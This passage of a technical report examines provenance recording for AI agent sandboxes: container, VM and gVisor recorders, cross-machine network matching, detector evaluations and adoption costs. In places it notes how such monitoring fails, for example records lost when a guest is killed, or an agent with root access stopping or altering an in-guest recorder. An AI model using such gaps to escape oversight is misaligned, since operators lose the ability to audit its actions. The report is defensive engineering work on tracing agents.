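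Adding the prefix gives the wrong path for files in a folder that the host shares with the container. If the host's /srv/project appears in the container as /work, P9, which runs on the host, uses /srv/project/config.yaml, not the prefixed form of /work/config.yaml. CLARION represents the mount as an edge between the two directories, so tracing the files inside them requires applying that edge to each file. Improv avoids the problem by identifying files by device and inode, since both paths lead to the same inode.

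Chen and colleagues compared CLARION with plain SPADE on several container engines. With four nginx web servers in Docker, SPADE's graph had 7,492 wrong or missing edges out of about 119,000. On Mesos, another engine, it had 30,304 out of about 67,000. These figures are minimums because the team counted only errors in process creation and file access.

The errors can change the conclusion of an investigation. In one staged attack, a script altered a library inside a container, and a Docker helper program running on the host then loaded it. In SPADE's graph, the host's own library appeared to have been altered, while CLARION's graph correctly showed the change to the container's library. In another attack, with a single malicious process, the two graphs were nearly the same, but only CLARION's showed that the process was inside a container.

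Containers took up to 4.2% longer to start with CLARION than with SPADE, and up to 15% longer than with no recording. The team didn't time the programs after start-up. Ten small services produced 182 GB of raw logs in a day with CLARION, about 4% more than with SPADE.

### Recording one container at a time

A whole-host recorder mixes a session's events with those of every other container. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* introduces saBPF, which can record just one container or a pod, a set of containers that the management system Kubernetes runs together. It does this by attaching each eBPF program to both a security hook and a control group. When a process opens a file, saBPF runs the programs attached to the file-open hook for the process's control group and then for each of its parent groups. A helper container in the pod collects the records and can send them elsewhere.

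ProvBPF is a provenance recorder built on saBPF that can write its graph in the PROV model. It slowed a kernel build by 5% and the PostMark benchmark by 16%, while CamFlow slowed them by 19% and 42%. However, ProvBPF lost about 98% of PostMark's file creations and deletions in the eAudit tests, so its low overhead may partly reflect missing events.

An operator can't load the 2021 version of saBPF into an unmodified kernel, because it needs kernel changes, including a new security module and changes to the eBPF verifier. The review *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026) nonetheless describes saBPF as avoiding extensive kernel modifications.

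Recording only an AI agent's container has the same drawback as following only its process tree. P9 runs outside the container, so the record would include the edit to config.yaml in the shared folder but not P9's read of it. To find report.html, the operator also needs a recorder on the host.

### Merging the graphs of similar containers

An operator who runs hundreds of sandboxes from one image will record the same start-up activity hundreds of times. Hassan, Lemay and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Scalable Cluster Auditing through Grammatical Inference over Provenance Graphs*, describe Winnower, which merges such repeated activity in three steps:

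1. Each machine removes details that differ between copies of a program. It drops process numbers and times, and replaces large groups of file names or network addresses with a shared prefix.
2. It learns a compact set of rules that can generate the remaining graph, merging nodes that have equivalent histories and effects.
3. A central monitor combines the rules from all machines and sends them back. From then on, a machine reports only activity that the rules can't generate.

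Winnower's monitor counts how many machines reported each behaviour, so an attack on one container stands out. In a 33-minute test with the Apache web server, Winnower reduced a graph of 1.04 million nodes to 32 nodes, and 485 MB of logs to 0.11 MB.

AI agents' sandboxes start alike but then do different work. Winnower's closest test to this was a simulated build service in which each container built a different Java project. Winnower reduced 301 MB of provenance data to 19 MB, a factor of about 16, compared with at least 230 in the other four attack scenarios. Hassan and colleagues suggest keeping a separate model for each project, which would help with repeated builds but less with tasks that an AI agent does only once.

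The merged graph also can't list a session's artifacts, because it may replace their names with a prefix. Winnower keeps the full graph on the machine that ran the container. An operator who rents that machine only while the sandbox is running has to copy the graph out before the rental ends.

### Containers that exist for one request

Serverless platforms run a short function in a container for each request, then delete the container or keep it briefly for reuse. *ALASTOR* (Datta, Polinsky and colleagues, 2022) puts a recorder inside each container. The *strace* tool captures system calls, and a proxy captures web requests, including the contents of encrypted ones. The recorder builds a local graph, which a central service collects at regular intervals. When the container receives a termination signal, it sends whatever the service hasn't yet collected. The service marks the container as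 terminated but keeps its node in the graph.

The final send is less dependable than the paper suggests. Datta and colleagues list SIGKILL among the signals that trigger it, but Linux doesn't let a process respond to SIGKILL. If the platform kills a container with that signal, all records since the last collection are lost.

In ALASTOR's main test, an attacker's first request downloaded a script into a container. The platform sent the second request to the same container, where it ran the script and copied a credit card database. ALASTOR's graph connected the two requests through the script. Epsagon, a commercial tracing tool, produced the same diagram whether or not the attack took place. One AI agent session can likewise affect a later one when an operator reuses a sandbox, so a container's identifier can't also serve as a session's identifier.

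ALASTOR added 13.7% to response times on average in a shopping application, but doubled the time of a text-analysis function that made many system calls. The overhead for a coding agent's builds may be closer to the second case.

### Virtual machines and user-space kernels

When P1 opens data.csv in a virtual machine, the guest's kernel handles the call. The host's kernel receives only block reads on a large disk image, made by the virtual machine's own process. A recorder on the host can log the time and size of those reads, but its graph will have no file name and no node for P1.

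gVisor has a similar effect with less machinery. It is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that handles a container's system calls itself instead of passing them to the host. Sysdig's *Falco extends to gVisor* quotes an engineer at Mercari who explains that this isolation had prevented the company from monitoring gVisor with Falco, a security tool that reads the host's system calls.

gVisor now has its own tracing. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes trace points for all system calls and for other events, such as the start of a container. gVisor sends these to a monitoring process outside the sandbox, and gVisor lets one such process serve every sandbox on the machine. An operator can configure the trace at container start-up, so that gVisor connects to the monitor before the application runs. This avoids the unknown files and processes that appear when recording starts late. According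 to gVisor (2022), the system can also supply full paths for file descriptors, add the container's identifier, and distinguish processes that somebody started in the container from outside.

gVisor's *seccheck* (2025) describes the stream as asynchronous, which means that a program can continue before the monitor has its record. Other recorders have lost events when their collectors fell behind, so an operator should count a known number of file writes under load before relying on the trace.

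The remaining option is to compare the sandbox's disk before and after the session. This needs no recorder and works with any guest, but it shows only the end result.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder on the host | Everything in a container that passes a hook; for a virtual machine, its network traffic and its use of shared folders | Processes and files inside a virtual machine | The host's kernel |
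| Recorder inside the guest | Which guest process read or wrote which file, and when | Records not yet sent when the guest stops; later use of the files outside | The guest's kernel, and everyone with root rights in the guest |
| gVisor's tracing | The sandbox's system calls, with paths | Later use of the files outside | gVisor and the monitoring process |
| Disk comparison | Which files changed, and their old and new contents | Reads, processes, the order of events, and files both created and deleted during the session | The software that takes the snapshots |

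Trust matters most when the recorder runs inside the guest, because an AI agent with root access there could stop it or change its records, even by accident while freeing disk space. Sending records out immediately, as WinSeal does, protects those sent before the agent interferes. A disk comparison on the host can reveal writes that the recorder missed.

The host's record is still useful with a virtual machine or gVisor. If config.yaml is in a shared folder, some process on the host has to write it for the sandbox. The host's graph then contains the path sandbox → config.yaml → P9 → report.html, with the whole sandbox as one node. This path is enough to find report.html, and the record from inside the sandbox can show which process made the edit.

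### A session whose sandbox is destroyed

Suppose the AI agent in the example runs in a container. The host directory /srv/project holds README.md, data.csv and config.yaml, and appears in the container as /work. The agent writes clean.py and summary.csv to /tmp/out, on the container's own disk. When the run ends, the operator's software copies summary.csv to a file store and deletes the container. P9 runs on the host that night, as before.

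The edited config.yaml, the stored copy of summary.csv and the push to R all outlive the container. The script clean.py does not, although the backward trace from summary.csv runs through it. To keep that trace usable, the operator has to save records at four points:

| When | What to save | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first command | The container's identifier, the image's digest, the list of shared folders, and copies or hashes of the files in them | The edit will replace the old config.yaml |
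| During the session | Events, sent out continuously, with the host's names beside the container's | The kernel can translate between the names only while the container exists |
| Just before deletion | The last events and the total count, any scripts left on the container's disk, and a hash of each exported file | Deletion removes the only copies |
| After deletion | The time of deletion, attached to the container's node | A silent container may have finished, or its recorder may have failed |

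If the sandbox crashes or reaches a time limit, the step before deletion may never happen. The operator then has only what the recorder had already sent out, and can tell from the missing final count that the record may be incomplete.

The image, the shared folder and the exported file each need a different identifier afterwards. The image's digest (a hash of its contents) is better than a tag such as "latest", which may later refer to a different image. Datta and colleagues point out that an investigator who finds a flaw in one container can also use the image identifier to help find others made from the same image.

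The operator should store the host's device and inode numbers for the shared folder and treat /work as a second name. A container's namespace numbers are less suitable as permanent names because Linux can reuse them after the container is gone.

The exported summary.csv is a new file in a different store, without its old path or inode. Its hash can show that its contents match what P1 wrote, but identical tables from two sessions have the same hash, so it can't identify which session the file came from. The software that makes the copy should therefore log the container's identifier, the old path and version, the hash, and the new location. If that software runs on the host, a recorder limited to the container will miss the copy.

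Some harnesses run outside the sandbox and send commands in, so the command's process (P1) is no longer a child of the harness's process (P0). With Docker, P0 sends the command to a background service that handles requests for every container on the machine. An ordinary trace through that service could link P1 to every session that had used the service earlier. The harness can avoid this by logging the container's identifier and P1's host process number and start time with each tool call, which gives the graph a direct edge from the call to P1.

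Storage rules also have to change for deleted sandboxes. A garbage collector like LogGC chooses which log entries to keep based on the files and processes that still exist, and almost nothing in a container exists after it is deleted. Datta and colleagues warn that this kind of pruning can destroy vital evidence on serverless platforms. The operator of an AI agent's sandbox should exempt the whole session from pruning until someone has reviewed it, including commands that changed nothing outside the container.

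## Effects that leave the machine over the network

When P0 pushes to R (event 10), the host's graph gains an edge from P0 to a network address and port, and perhaps a count of the bytes sent. Git normally encrypts the push, so the kernel's record doesn't show which branch changed. The graph also lacks the build that the push started on another server and anything that used its result.

Even an unencrypted transfer leaves few details in a provenance log. In a test of Hi-Fi, Pohly and colleagues used simulated malware to steal a password file in two ways. One version uploaded the file to a web server, and the other wrote it directly to a port on a remote machine. Both versions left the same log entries, a read of the file followed by a send on a socket.

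### Actions that end at a socket

In their survey of provenance for AI agents, Wang and colleagues point out that a tool call may change outside systems or send messages, sometimes irreversibly. In each of these cases, the host's graph shows only a connection:

| Action | What the host's graph lacks | Identifier to save |
|---|---|---|
| Push to a repository | The branch, the commits and any builds they start | Commit hash |
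| Write to a hosted database | The rows changed and the programs that read them | Transaction number, if the database returns one |
| Call to a cloud provider's interface | The server, storage or permission that changed | Request ID |
| Call to a remote tool server | Everything the tool did, including its calls to other services | Request or run ID |
| Email | The recipients and what they did with the message | The message's ID header |
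| Model call | The prompt, the response and the provider's processing | Response ID |

Monitors such as AgentSight that read traffic at the encryption library can recover the prompt and response, but not what happened on the provider's servers.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives an example in which two AI agents help a company comply with financial rules. One calls a fraud-scoring service, a database of regulations and the company's own services, and both use models hosted elsewhere. Different organisations control these systems, so no single operator can install a recorder on all of them.

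### Matching connections when both machines record

If the operator also runs R's server and has a recorder there, one machine's graph shows P0 sending to a socket, and the other's shows a server process receiving from another socket. To join the graphs, both recorders must use the same name for whatever passed between the machines.

Hi-Fi treats the receiving socket's queue as a file that the sender writes and the receiver reads. The sender chooses the queue's identifier, which combines a random number generated at boot with a counter. It puts this identifier in the IP options, an optional field in a packet's header, so both machines can log it. A TCP connection, the kind that Git and most websites use, keeps the same identifiers until it closes. In a test with three virtual machines, the combined logs showed a worm spreading from the first machine to the second and then to the third. Hi-Fi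 logs data from a machine that doesn't run it as coming from an "unknown" source.

Someone on the network could remove or change these identifiers, so in LPM, Bates and colleagues replace them with a digital signature that covers the packet's contents and the unchanging parts of its header. The receiving kernel drops any packet whose signature is wrong. Signing each packet reduced throughput from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second, and using one signature for every ten packets reduced it to about 1,600.

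The slowdown could be worse on a real network because both ends of the test ran on one machine, where packets are usually much larger than on Ethernet. Each signature took 1.2 milliseconds, so one processor core could sign only about 10 megabits per second of ordinary 1,500-byte packets. Operators can instead use Hi-Fi's unsigned identifiers, which have a negligible effect on speed. Firewalls on the public internet often drop packets with IP options, so both methods work best on a network that one organisation controls.

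CamFlow matches packets between machines without adding anything to them. Each machine builds an identifier from fields that normally stay the same in transit: the packet's ID number, both addresses and ports, the protocol, and the TCP sequence number, which gives the data's position in the stream. The identifiers no longer match when a router replaces private addresses with a shared public one, as many do. Pasquier and colleagues suggest comparing the packets' contents, times or approximate lengths in such cases. They did not measure the overhead of matching separately from CamFlow's other overhead.

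TRACE uses a similar method for whole connections. Each machine creates a network node from the connection's start time and the addresses and ports at both ends. The start time distinguishes connections that reuse the same ports, but the machines' clocks have to agree, or the matching program has to accept small differences. Linux audit records omit the local address and port, so TRACE adds a kernel module, netio, to report them. Each machine stores its own records, and a query can join the machines' graphs at identical network nodes.

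This design needs no coordination between machines, but it worked poorly in adversarial tests. In one attack, the attackers logged in to Host A with stolen credentials and used it to reach Host B. TRACE recorded activity on both hosts, but the data did not include the connection between them. In seven other attacks from the same series of tests, the connection that started the attack was missing from the data. The overheads that Irshad and colleagues report, 18% in time and 10% in space, are for splitting Firefox into units, not for tracking connections.

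Newer tools can add tags without a modified kernel. *ChainScope* (Hong, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to write identifiers into the IP options. This works for encrypted traffic because the packet's header is not encrypted. ChainScope is meant to find delays in applications made of many small services, so it can follow just a sample of requests. Sampling 1% of them reduced throughput by less than 4%.

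A provenance record must include every request, but without sampling, ChainScope's components consumed up to a full processor core and couldn't keep up. Hong and colleagues note that a tracer recording everything doesn't need tags, because it can match TCP sequence numbers afterward, much as CamFlow does.

### Passing an identifier to a service with its own records

The remote system R usually belongs to another organisation, which won't install the operator's recorder but probably keeps its own log. The harness can send an identifier for the session and turn with each request. If R logs the identifier, somebody can later use it to match R's log to the operator's record.

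The W3C's *traceparent* web header carries an identifier from one service to the next. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that harnesses use to call tools on other servers, lets requests carry the same identifier in their metadata. An example in *Server Context*, the documentation for the protocol's Ruby toolkit, also includes a session ID and a request ID. The toolkit passes *traceparent* to the server's code unchanged, but the server's developer has to connect it to a tracing system. An operator should therefore check that each service logs the identifier.

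Moreau, Hartig and colleagues (2013), in *PROV-AQ*, describe how to find another organisation's provenance records over the web. The W3C published this as a Note, which doesn't have the status of a Recommendation like PROV-DM. A server can add three kinds of link to its response:

- *has_provenance* gives the address of a provenance record for the requested item.
- *has_query_service* gives the address of a service that answers questions about the item's provenance.
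- *pingback* gives an address where anyone who uses the item can report what they did with it.

The first two help with backward traces. For example, when P0 fetches W, a link could lead to a record of who wrote the page.

The third, pingback, helps with forward traces. Suppose R provides a pingback address with config.yaml. A build server downloads the file, uses it, and sends R the address of its own provenance record. If R publishes the addresses it receives, the operator can follow config.yaml into the build. The records should identify the exact commit, because the main branch may contain something different a week later.

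But nobody has to send a report, and R may ignore any it receives, so someone may have used the file even if R has no report of it. Moreau and colleagues also warn that records can be wrong or contradict one another, and that the provenance of a public file may contain private information.

### When only a list of contacts remains

If the remote service doesn't provide a matching record or log an identifier, the operator can get only a list of network connections from the graph. The list can include each connection's process, address, port, time and perhaps the number of bytes transferred.

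The harness can add a record of what it sent to the provenance graph. *PACE* (2026) describes a system that checks AI agents' tool calls. Before each call, the system saves a fixed copy of every argument and looks for the same value among those it has already recorded. If one service returned a ticket number and the AI agent passes that number to another service, the graph can link the two calls.

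The operator can also compare the remote service's state before and after an action. Listing R's branches and their latest commits before and after event 10 would show which branch moved. This comparison would not show the build, and it could include a colleague's push from the same few seconds.

### Proxies, shared connections, queues and shared accounts

A proxy forwards requests from many machines over its own connections. Suppose 40 machines each send one request through a proxy, which forwards them all to R over a single connection. Matching connections gives 40 edges into the proxy and one edge out, so the graph doesn't show which machine sent the request that changed R.

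OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI*, the documentation for an eBPF tracing tool, explains that proxies and load balancers that handle whole requests discard the original packets and send new ones, so any tags in those packets are lost. ChainScope can run on the proxy, where it gives the oldest waiting identifier to the next outgoing message and corrects for some requests that finish out of order. The match can still be wrong because, as *TraceWeaver* (Ashok et al., 2024) points out, the communication software can't determine which incoming request caused which outgoing one without the application's help. An identifier inside the request is more reliable, as long as the proxy forwards it.

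Reusing an encrypted connection causes a similar problem on a single machine. A harness might send 300 requests to a cloud provider over one connection, where 299 read data and one deletes a database. A connection-level graph has the same edges whether or not the deletion happened. OBI can put a tag in the TCP header of encrypted traffic, but the tag applies to the whole connection, so it can't distinguish individual requests. For Go programs, OBI can add an identifier to the request before encryption by writing to the program's memory. It is simpler for the harness to add the identifier itself.

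*Nexus* (2026) describes a platform that queues accepted requests and returns a run identifier before the work is finished. The platform records acceptance and completion separately, and the harness should too, because an accepted request may still fail. The original connection may close hours before the work runs, so matching connections can trace a request only as far as the queue. To trace it further, the harness needs to save the run identifier and check the result later. It also shouldn't rely only on an identifier of its own, because the platform replaces values that callers put in certain reserved fields.

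Shared credentials make it difficult to tell who acted. If the AI agent pushes with the user's access token, R's log attributes the push to the user. The user may push from the same laptop a minute later, so the address and time aren't enough to tell the two apart. An identifier in the request helps if R logs it. It is better to give the AI agent its own account, with a new credential for each session. If the service logs which credential made each change, the operator can list the session's direct changes even if every other identifier is lost. The list would leave out a build that R starts under a different account.

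### Completeness claims that no longer hold

Bates and colleagues claim completeness for the files, sockets and other data types that one machine's kernel controls. A record can be complete in this sense and still be nearly useless to the operator. If an AI agent makes 300 calls to remote tools and writes no local files, its graph may contain one process and a few connections. No event is missing, but the graph doesn't identify any artifact the session changed.

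When an AI agent works mainly through remote services, a forward trace can't find everything the session affected, even with a complete host record. A backward trace also can't find all the origins of a local file if some of its data came from a service. The graph can still show which addresses the session contacted directly, although behind a proxy this may be only the proxy's address.

The claim can fail even for files on the same machine. Suppose P0 pushes the new config.yaml to R, and the next morning a deployment program on the same host downloads it from R and installs it. If the recorder creates a separate node for each connection, no path links the push to the download, and the forward trace misses the installed file.

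If the recorder instead uses one node for R's address, the trace includes the installed file, but also every other program that later downloads anything from that address. The operator can find the right download by its commit hash if the harness logged the commit it pushed and the deployment program logged the one it installed.

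## Why few organisations run these systems

Even on a single Linux machine, where a recorder can capture nearly every change to a file, few organisations keep a provenance graph. The likely explanations are that recording uses too many resources, kernel code is hard to maintain, the results are imprecise, the data organisations already collect is unsuitable, and nobody wants to pay. In *Are we there yet?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people who buy and build security tools about some of these explanations.

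### What security managers objected to in 2023

The study concerns endpoint detection and response (EDR), in which a sensor on each computer sends events to a server that looks for attacks. Conventional EDR products raise separate alarms, while provenance-based ones use a graph to show which alarms belong to the same attack.

Dong and colleagues interviewed ten technical managers, five at organisations that use EDR and five at vendors. All ten considered provenance-based tools more effective. Two user companies, ByteDance and Meituan, had adopted them, as had two vendors, Tencent Security and Trend Micro. These interviews can't be used to estimate how common adoption is, because the team recruited experienced managers at prominent organisations, mostly in China. Two of the ten worked for organisations that also employed some of the researchers.

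The managers' main objection was operating cost. Eight ranked the burden on the monitored computers first, and only two considered accuracy in their decision. Dong and colleagues explain that managers can't observe how much a future attack would cost, so once a tool detects enough attacks in a trial, managers treat the expected loss as fixed and compare running costs.

The team then sent a questionnaire and received 48 replies, 37 of them usable. The most common answers were that a tool should slow a computer by less than 3% and meet the limits in the table below. The other columns show how three published detectors performed on data from more than 300 computers belonging to a security company's customers.

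| Requirement | Wanted | HOLMES | ProvDetector | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory per computer | Under 20 MB | 84 MB | 240 MB | 219 MB |
| Graph nodes per alarm | Under 50 | 81 | 5 | 17,853 |
| Alarms per computer per day | Under 0.1 | 12.1 | 56.3 | 0.13 |

UNICORN raised few alarms but returned an enormous graph with each. ProvDetector's graphs were tiny, but it would raise about 17,000 alarms a day for 300 computers. Buyers' limits on alarms and graph size are preferences, and a buyer might accept a little more. But one vendor described a trial that failed because the server ran out of memory after 40 of the customer's 1,200 computers, each of which needed 800 MB.

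In the study, recording the Nginx web server with the standard Linux audit daemon added 821% overhead on a virtual machine with one processor core, but 10.9% on one with 32 cores. The collector can use only one core, so on the smallest machine it had to share that core with the web server. LTTng, a faster tracer, slowed Nginx by 1.4% to 26.3%, and programs that mostly compute, such as file compressors, slowed by less than 3% on average. The objection to overhead was therefore sound in 2023, but the amount of overhead depended heavily on the collector and the workload.

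### Cheaper collection since then

Recording has become easier to maintain. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* reports that a separately distributed kernel module needs its own build for every kernel version, while eBPF programs are safer and partly portable. An operator needs Linux 6.0 or later to attach an eBPF security hook to a single container. The only older versions still under long-term support, 5.10 and 5.15, lose it in December 2026. Kernel maintenance explains why LPM and PASS died out, but it is a weak reason not to start recording now.

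The same study measured eBPF's extra processor time at roughly 1% for starting processes, 1–2% for accepting network connections and 7–9% for creating files. Each test captured only one kind of event, so a full recorder would use more. eAudit's slowdown is 5.8% even without its most demanding benchmarks, which is above the 3% limit that respondents chose most often.

Reliability remains a problem. The study examined eight provenance systems and five other collectors and concluded that most can't guarantee that events arrive intact and without gaps. For example, a program can give the kernel a file name, wait for the recorder to copy it, and change the name before the kernel uses it. In Linux 6.14, 69% of system calls take at least one argument of this kind. Security hooks run after the kernel has made its own copy, so they are less vulnerable to this trick.

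The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists gaps in telemetry, differences between operating systems and applications, and overhead as limits on deployment. One system it covers used 7–8% of each computer's processor time.

### Detectors that do well on old datasets

Security teams usually want a provenance system to tell them which activity is an attack. Published detectors report nearly perfect results, but Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, re-implemented eight of them and judged them unfit for practical use. They found nine shortcomings. Six concern how researchers test and tune the systems:

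- alerts that cover too much of the graph
- measures that ignore whether a detector finds each separate attack
- badly chosen alarm thresholds
- comparisons with untuned rivals
- unreported variation between runs
- training on the test data

The other three are needless complexity, poor scaling and the lack of real-time detection. These are harder to fix because they come from the designs themselves.

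Coarse alerts make the reported accuracy misleading. Some researchers counted every node within two steps of an attack as malicious, so flagging a harmless neighbour counted as a correct detection. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that a manual check found only 41 to 123 malicious nodes per dataset, where earlier work labelled thousands. They describe current detectors as "nowhere near ready for real-world use".

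The team's own detector, Velox, is a small neural network that reads the names of two connected nodes and predicts which system call joins them. It matched or beat the complex systems on five of seven DARPA datasets. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tested an even simpler detector, a list of the program names and paths seen in training. Across four datasets, the list matched or beat the trained detectors on key measures. The attacks in these datasets apparently stand out by their unfamiliar names, so the datasets are a poor test of whether the graph helps.

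Unfamiliar names are much more common in ordinary work. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on data from two commercial security services with about 15,000 users in total. On one computer where new files and commands appeared every day, three of the five wrongly flagged more than 23% of the harmless activity. Performance also fell when the researchers trained a detector on one computer and used it on another. Grouping similar processes cut one detector's false alarm rate from about 25% to 10%.

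An AI agent that writes new scripts all day would probably cause the same false alarms. But these results are about recognising attacks, which a forward trace from a session doesn't require because the operator already knows where to start.

### What commercial sensors leave out

Many organisations already run endpoint detection and response (EDR) sensors, and using their data would avoid running a second recorder. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026) tried this with Carbon Black, a commercial EDR product, in *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*. Carbon Black records that a process opened a file, but not each read and write or when the process closed the file. An edge in the provenance graph therefore has a start time but stays open until one of the processes involved ends.

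Suppose P0 writes clean.py and fetches the page W an hour later. A recorder that logs each write can rule out W as a source for the script. Carbon Black's data doesn't show whether P0 wrote to clean.py again after the fetch, so the graph has to include a path from W to the script. Liu and colleagues note that the sensor's designers had no reason to record more, because its detection rules check only whether an access happened, not how often or in what order.

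Windows makes the graph much larger. In a staged attack on a small network, the attack graph had 33 nodes on a Linux file server and 3,173 on a Windows server with a roughly comparable workload. Windows uses service programs for many jobs that Linux does inside the kernel, where they don't appear in the graph. Each service program becomes a node that appears to link unrelated programs, and one service process was connected to more than 1,900 others. Windows also keeps settings in a central database, the registry, and the sensor records access to it. One Windows process was linked to more than 290,000 files and registry entries, compared with fewer than 8,000 for the most connected process on Linux.

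Liu and colleagues reduced the Windows graphs by 91% to 98% with four rules:

1. Ignore 80 system services whose conversations with different programs are independent.
2. For other shared services, follow only events within two seconds of each other.
3. Merge files and registry entries with similar paths.
4. Remove any file or registry entry that only one process touched.

Every step of the attack remained connected. But the last two rules would be harmful when tracing an AI agent's work. The third could replace a file's name with that of a similar file. The fourth would remove summary.csv and report.html from the example session, because only P1 touched the first and only P9 touched the second, and these are the files the operator wants to find. An operator could use only the first two rules, though the graph would be larger.

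Other products may be less suitable than Carbon Black. CrowdStrike has 58 event types for file writes but, as far as Liu and colleagues could tell, none for file reads. Its data could show the edit to config.yaml but not that P9 read the file that night.

### SherAgent in production

SherAgent, the alert-tracing system that Li and colleagues built with a large internet company, is good evidence that provenance can be worth paying for. People need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert, so handling SherAgent's more than 50,000 production alerts by hand would have taken roughly 9,000 to 18,000 hours. The model calls SherAgent used to investigate them cost under $5,400 in total.

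*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that AI agents could make provenance analysis a routine part of incident response instead of a specialised job for the most important cases. That would address the labour costs that managers complained about in 2023. Five of the ten analysts in SherAgent's user study said it saved them more than ten minutes per case. All ten worked for the company and already checked its results every day, so they may not be typical.

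However, the company didn't have to justify the cost of collecting data for SherAgent, because it already stored detailed process, file and network logs. SherAgent can also work around missing edges in the graph. Expired logs caused 61.8% of the errors the team analysed, so keeping logs longer might have helped more than a better model.

One SherAgent case involved Windsurf, an AI coding editor. An alert about a Python process led back through PowerShell, a Windows command shell, to the editor. SherAgent classified this route as harmless and traced the script to a downloaded archive instead. Process names alone couldn't show whether the editor's AI agent or the user had started the shell. Security teams will face this question more often as more people use such editors, and they will need the harness's log as well as the system's to answer it.

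### Whether AI agents change the case

Several of the problems that deter managers come from looking for an unknown intruder. The operator of an AI agent knows which process to watch before it starts and wants to know what it changed, so there are no alarms to sort. The server also doesn't have to keep every computer's graph in memory, because it can read the stored events when somebody asks for a trace.

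Storage is also easier to plan for agent sessions than for intrusion detection, which may need records going back months. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025), a paper on compressing provenance graphs, cites an industry report in which intruders went unnoticed for more than 188 days on average. An agent session has a known start and end, so the operator can review it within days and then keep less detail. Deleting everything after the review would be a mistake, because some effects appear later, as in the sessions studied by Khan and Kumar K S.

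The managers interviewed by Dong and colleagues considered 15 to 100 MB of storage per computer per day acceptable. A machine running ten sessions a day would need about 83 MB a day, by the earlier estimate, if it used a compact log with causality-preserving reduction. That is within the managers' range, but an ordinary database would need about 1.6 GB a day for the same events.

An AI agent also spends part of each session waiting for the model, and a recorder barely slows that part. If tools run for a fraction f of the session and the recorder slows them by a fraction p, the session's length increases by a fraction f × p. For example, if tools run for 15 minutes of a one-hour session, a recorder that slows them by 10% adds 1.5 minutes, or 2.5% of the session. The audit daemon slowed a benchmark of many small files by 116%, even on a 32-core virtual machine. With that slowdown, it would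 add over 17 minutes to the same session.

When a server runs many sessions, less of the recorder's work fits into idle processor time, because other sessions use the processor while one waits. The operator then has to pay for all of the recorder's processor time. Cui and colleagues measured 0.6% to 3.7% more kernel processor time with Agent-Warden, which records only process and file events.

These advantages shrink or disappear in three common situations:

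| Where the AI agent works | Why recording is less attractive | What may serve better |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly through remote tools | The graph ends at a network connection | The services' own logs, with a separate account for each session |
| In a short-lived sandbox on a rented platform | The operator may have no access to the host's kernel | Tracing by the platform, or a comparison of the disk before and after |
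| On a Windows or macOS desktop | CamFlow, eAudit and Agent-Warden need a Linux kernel | A Linux virtual machine for the AI agent, plus the desktop's existing sensor |

On a serverless platform, the only way to record system calls may be ptrace, which lets one process trace another. It is slow, and each process can have only one tracer, so a program can block the recorder by attaching another tracer first. Many people run AI agents on desktops, where Windows is far more common than Linux. Liu and colleagues cite figures from May 2025 that put Windows on 70% of workstations and Linux on 4%. An operator can record an agent inside a Linux virtual machine, but the recording won't include what desktop programs later do with files in a shared folder.

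Existing products supply parts of the record. Claude Code can restore edits made with its own file tools, gVisor can export a sandbox's system calls, and Carbon Black records processes and the files they open. But gVisor and Carbon Black don't record model calls, so an operator would have to join their data to the harness's log to connect a prompt to report.html.

It is also unclear who would pay for that work. Dong and colleagues' respondents buy or build tools against attackers, so their answers are weak evidence about teams that run AI agents. Those teams may find the benefit easier to measure, because they can count the hours staff spend working out what a session changed and repairing it, while a security manager has to guess the cost of an attack that hasn't happened. The best place to try whole-system provenance is on an organisation's own Linux servers, especially where AI agents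 edit files that scheduled jobs and other programs use.
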